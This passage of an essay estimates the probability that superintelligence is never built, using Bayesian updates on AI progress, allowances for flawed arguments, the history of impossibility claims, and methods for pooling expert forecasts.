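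In practice, he would probably also conclude that his timeline had been too short. Davidson allows for this by giving weight to several timelines. Someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should have given them 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. Because failure shifts much of the weight to slower timelines, it raises the probability of "never" less than it would if he considered only one timeline.

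A searcher can be right to continue even while losing hope. Falk and her co-authors describe a man in the dark who tries one key after another without knowing whether he has the right bunch. Each failure makes him doubt the bunch more, but he is right to go on because each new key is slightly more likely to work than the last. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best plan is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. Wu's searcher, who pays for each new approach, eventually stops creating them if the problem may be impossible. Whether doubt ends the search for superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much it costs to try something new.

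### What progress shows

Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do, so his 12% is a reasonable starting point for someone who wants to take progress into account. An expert surveyed in 2026 has already seen that progress, and adjusting their answer for it would count it twice.

The size of the update depends on how much more likely the observed advances are if superintelligence is attainable than if it isn't. If they are four times as likely, the odds of "never" fall from 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136, to a quarter of that, 0.034, which is a probability of about 3%. The ratio of 4 is only an illustration, and the table shows the results for other ratios.

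| How many times likelier the advances are if superintelligence is attainable | From 12% | From 30% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 4% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |

To choose a likelihood ratio, a forecaster has to ask how likely the evidence would be if each reason for "never" were true. If machines could only repeat what people had already worked out, the new theorems they have proved would be very surprising. That evidence could justify a ratio of 50 or more against this barrier. But if AI can surpass people only where answers are easy to check, we should expect its success in mathematics and programming, so the ratio is about 1.

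Suppose the 12% is split equally between barriers that AI should already have hit and barriers that still lie ahead. A ratio of 50 reduces the first 6 points to almost nothing, but the other 6 stay, so "never" falls only to about 6.5%. The overall ratio can't go above 2, however strong the evidence against the barriers AI has passed. An overall ratio of 4 would require at least three quarters of the original probability to have been on barriers that would have stopped AI, or made its progress unlikely, by now.

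Counting the same progress several times would also make the ratio too high. If five independent successes each favoured attainability by 2 to 1, the combined ratio would be 32 to 1. But five benchmarks that improve because the same model got better are closer to one piece of evidence.

In Davidson's model of separate achievements, AGI might need 1,000 achievements of unrelated difficulty, and completing 997 of them would reveal nothing about how hard the last three are. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/2 for each, three that remained unfinished after 64 years of work would have a 0.8% chance of all being finished by 2036 and a 22% chance by 2120. Davidson calls the assumption of independence aggressive. In practice, the same general methods have improved AI at many different tasks, so success at some tasks is evidence about others.

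One commenter in the 2011 discussion doubted that progress was evidence at all. The commenter listed things computers could already do, such as beating people at chess and recognising speech, and asked whether anyone knew what evidence to look for. The best answer is to say in advance what would count as evidence. Another commenter did this, saying that if there were still no human-like AI in fifty years, and nothing obvious such as a collapse of civilisation had prevented it, it would be time to take Penrose's doubts seriously. Someone who expects AI to level off could likewise name an ability it will still lack in 2030.

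Progress is evidence against superintelligence being impossible or unreachable, but it is little evidence about whether development will stop first. Suppose a forecaster starts with 12% on "impossible" or "unreachable", 3% on "unbuilt" and 85% on arrival. A likelihood ratio of 4 against "impossible" or "unreachable" cuts the 12 points to 3 and leaves the others unchanged. After rescaling to 100%, "impossible" or "unreachable" has 3.3%, and so does "unbuilt". The chance that development stops has risen slightly and now makes up half the probability of "never".

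AI progress can indirectly raise or lower the chance that superintelligence is never built. If superintelligence is close, there is less time for a catastrophe to prevent it. But rapid progress could also frighten governments into banning it, or help someone cause such a catastrophe.

### Doubt about the arguments themselves

Even a proof that superintelligence is impossible might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for calculations of very unlikely disasters. If *X* is an event and *A* means that an argument about it is sound, then

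P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report.

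Suppose a forecaster gives an impossibility argument a 5% chance of being sound, and would put the chance that superintelligence never arrives at 4% if the argument is unsound. Then P(never) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8%. The argument adds just under 5 points, and no argument for "never" can add more than its chance of being sound. If the argument turns out to be flawed, the forecaster should return to 4%, not 50%.

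The same limit applies to arguments that superintelligence is certain to arrive. If such an argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and "never" would have a 20% chance without it, "never" still has a 2% chance.

Ord and his co-authors separate three kinds of mistake. A calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team used imperial units and another used metric. A model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored reactions in one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. The underlying theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more heat.

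Arguments about superintelligence contain similar mistakes. Stiefel and Coggan made an arithmetical error, but a flaw in their model, the assumption that a machine must match the brain's complexity, did far more damage. Van Rooij and colleagues' mathematics may be correct, but they applied it to a much wider class of problems than human behaviour. A mistake like Kelvin's is the hardest to allow for because it involves something nobody has thought of, which could be either an obstacle to superintelligence or a shortcut to it.

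Long arguments deserve particular suspicion. Ord and colleagues discuss an argument of about 30 steps that a particle collider is safe. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. The steps in an argument about superintelligence are much less certain. If ten steps are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 60%.

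Several independent arguments for a conclusion support it better than one, because all of them have to fail before it loses their support. According to a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, any tiny black holes it produced would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature. Even if that argument failed too, the survival of very dense stars showed that such black holes couldn't destroy the Earth quickly. The case that superintelligence is attainable is partly like this. If learning from data reaches a limit, engineers might still copy the brain or imitate evolution. But these routes share some assumptions, including that human-level intelligence can be greatly exceeded, and they all fail if that is false.

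### The record of impossibility claims

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, and the first reactor ran in 1942. In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a law from such cases, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls something impossible.

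Other impossibility claims have held up well. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion, or for squaring the circle, doubling the cube or trisecting the angle with ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that the three constructions are impossible, and perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy. Alchemists never found a chemical way to turn lead into gold. Physicists have since made gold from other elements, but the process costs far more than the gold is worth.

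How reliable past predictions look depends largely on which examples people pick. People retell stories about famous scientists who wrongly called something impossible, but rarely remember everyone who correctly said that a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) lists technology forecasts that came true. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could travel into space, 41 years before one did, and Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it selected these cases and that the failed forecasts might make the record look far worse.

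A complete list would still be hard to interpret, because an impossibility claim can be refuted suddenly, while a correct one may never be confirmed. Suppose that, of 100 such claims, inventors have refuted 30, mathematicians or physicists have proved 10, and 60 remain open. Anywhere from 30% to 90% of the claims could be wrong, because nobody can tell which of the open ones will hold up.

Davidson suggested collecting the central aims of many scientific fields and counting how often researchers achieved them, but the reference class he used was "ambitious but feasible" technology. That class can help estimate how long a feasible technology takes, but it can't show how often an aim turns out to be impossible, because it excludes impossible aims by definition.

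The reason behind an impossibility claim is a better guide to whether it will hold than the overall record of such claims. The Paris Academy's claims survived because a theorem or a well-tested law turned out to support them. Rutherford based his claim only on knowing of no method that would work. The case against superintelligence is so far closer to Rutherford's, because no established law or theorem rules it out. But Rutherford's claim is only one possible comparison. Many aims that break no known law, such as reversing old age, remain unachieved after centuries of interest.

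### Pooling experts who disagree

Suppose nine experts each give "never" a 2% chance and a tenth gives it 60%. The plain average is 7.8% and the median is 2%. The geometric average of their odds, which is the tenth root of the ten odds multiplied together, gives a probability of about 3%.

| Probabilities of never | Plain average | Geometric average of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 2%, one at 60% | 7.8% | 3% | 2% |
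| Nine at 10%, one at 0% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Nine at 2%, one at 100% | 11.8% | 100% | 2% |

The plain average gives a minority who say "never" weight in proportion to their number. With the geometric average, a single expert who says exactly 0% or 100% determines the result, whatever the others say. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. These answers are common in surveys because people round. Anyone who uses a geometric average should therefore first replace them with something like 0.1% and 99.9%, though the choice of replacement affects the result.

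Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that a plain average of experts' probabilities can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best way to find the truth. For accuracy, they favour a geometric method when experts have the same information and a multiplicative one when each has private information. Suppose three experts start at 10% for "never", and each sees evidence that halves the odds, lowering their estimate to 5.3%. If they all saw the same evidence, the group's estimate should also be 5.3%, but if they saw three independent pieces of evidence, the odds should halve three times, giving 1.4%. AI experts mostly read the same papers and use the same models, so they are closer to the case of shared evidence.

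*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average. In its example, one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a layperson has no idea which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric average of the odds gives 3.2%. The plain average is exactly right if one expert has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does.

Disagreement about "never" is often between views that can't be combined into a compromise. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, think that a machine can't have general intelligence, while most AI researchers think it can. A plain weighted average therefore seems the better default for "never", with each view weighted by how likely it is to be right. If every expert counted equally, the answer would depend on which experts were invited.

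The safe way to pool whole timelines is to work out each expert's overall forecast first and then average the forecasts. Suppose expert A rules out "never" and gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2050. Expert B gives "never" a 50% chance and, if superintelligence does arrive, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050, so B's overall forecast is 10%. The average of the two forecasts is 45%. Averaging the probabilities of "never" (25%) and the conditional timelines (50%) separately, and then combining them, gives only 0.75 × 50% = 37.5%. This is too low because it gives B's view of the timing as much weight as A's, even though B thinks arrival is only half as likely.

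### The case for more than 10%

The probabilities of "impossible", "unreachable" and "unbuilt" add up, so 4% on each is enough for 12%. None of these figures would be extreme.

Superintelligence could be impossible under Bostrom's definition, which requires success in virtually all domains, if machines can never surpass people in fields that lack clear feedback. It could also be possible but too hard to design, since nobody has found a good upper limit on the difficulty. Evolution gives a limit only for human-level minds, and that limit is weak if such minds evolved on Earth through great luck. Progress so far has done little to rule out obstacles that AI has not yet met. Finally, superintelligence could be within reach but never built. If each year brings a 2% chance that it arrives and a 0.1% chance that development ends permanently, the chance that it is never built is about 5%.

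Surveys give some support for assigning "never" a real probability. Answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey imply an average probability of 4–18% that human-level AI never arrives, even if no major disruptions occur, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. But those answers predate modern AI.

The weakest part of this case is the claim of permanence. An obstacle in one field or with one method counts only if nobody ever finds a way around it, and a catastrophe counts only if nobody ever recovers. Someone who gives 4% to each type of failure should check that they haven't included futures in which superintelligence arrives late, such as in 2400.

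### The case for less than 1%

The human brain runs on 20 watts, evolution produced it without foresight, and there is no reason to think it is close to the best possible mind. Computers can already run faster than brains, copy what they learn and draw far more power. AI has surpassed people in one field after another, and it does more and more of the research that improves it. Superintelligence would be impossible or unreachable only if every route failed, including those nobody has thought of yet, however long people and machines kept trying.

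Fast progress also leaves little time for anything to stop it. If each year superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving and development has a 0.1% chance of ending permanently, development ends first in only 0.3% of futures. "Unbuilt" can then fit within the 1%, unless governments impose a lasting ban.

To get the total below 1%, "impossible" and "unreachable" together also have to fall to about 0.5%. Starting from Davidson's 12%, that requires AI's progress so far to be about 27 times as likely if superintelligence is attainable than if it is not. Less than 4% of the original doubt could then be about barriers that AI has not yet reached. This is hard to defend, because a superintelligence by definition goes well beyond what AI has achieved so far.

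Someone could instead start much lower, at 2%, and a ratio of about 4 would then be enough to reach 0.5%. A physicist who sees the brain as an ordinary physical system, and the human level of intelligence as an accident of evolution, might well have started at 2% in 1956. Davidson's 10% was also an intuition, so different starting points account for much of the gap between 1% and 10%.
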